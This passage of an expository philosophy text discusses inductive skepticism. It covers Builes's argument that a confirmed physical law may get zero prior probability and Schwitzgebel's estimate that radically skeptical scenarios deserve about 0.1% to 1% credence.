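White's defense therefore fails, but the agnostic's argument also has a weakness. It depends on the demand for independent support, which threatens every method of reasoning. We cannot show that deduction is reliable without reasoning deductively, and the skeptic's argument uses deduction. This gives us a reason to reject the demand. If some basic methods can be reasonable without independent support, the agnostic has to explain why induction is not one of them, though we have not proved that it is.

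Builes tries to give the skeptic a positive argument from a weaker premise than indifference. The premise is that when two worlds fit your evidence equally well, you may be uncertain which is actual. If there are uncountably many rival worlds, his theorem then implies that you may give an exact law of physics zero probability, however well scientists have confirmed it. This allows skeptical priors without ruling out ordinary ones, so, as Builes acknowledges, it does not follow that scientists are irrational to believe the law. To show that, the skeptic needs the stronger premise that certainty in such cases is irrational.

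### How much doubt may remain

A prior can favor ordinary worlds without excluding skeptical ones. Schwitzgebel suggests a combined credence of 0.1% to 1% in all radically skeptical scenarios, give or take a factor of ten. Your experience doesn't change the odds between the worlds that fit it. So if each of those worlds contains one person with your experiences, a 1% credence in the skeptical ones means they had about 1/99 of the prior weight of the ordinary ones.

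He reaches his figure by adding up specific doubts. He is about 99.9% confident that he is awake. He thinks there is a 20% chance that his favorite theory of dreams is wrong and, if it is, a 20% chance that he often dreams of ordinary days at the office. This gives a 4% chance that such dreams are common, and he doesn't see how to get from there to a credence of 0.001% or less that he is dreaming now. He gives roughly 0.1% to living in a simulation so small or unstable that most of his ordinary beliefs are false, and another 0.1% to cosmological possibilities, such as being a Boltzmann brain. He adds a little more for scenarios he has overlooked.

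Schwitzgebel offers these estimates to people who already trust their senses and wonder whether they should trust them completely. One might object that the doubts undermine themselves, because if you are dreaming, you can't rely on your memories of research about dreams. He replies with the case of someone whose only information about the outside world comes from video feeds. If the feeds show evidence that they are unreliable, this person should trust them less rather than dismiss the evidence because it came from the feeds. He accepts that a credence above 50% in one particular skeptical scenario would probably be unstable, but a small credence spread over many is not.

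Doubt on this scale makes little practical difference. On a spring day, Schwitzgebel was torn between weeding the garden, which would pay off later, and reading Borges, which he would enjoy at once. If both options were initially worth exactly 3 points, a 1% chance that the world is not what it seems lowers the value of reading to 2.995 and that of weeding to 2.980, which slightly favors reading, the option he chose.
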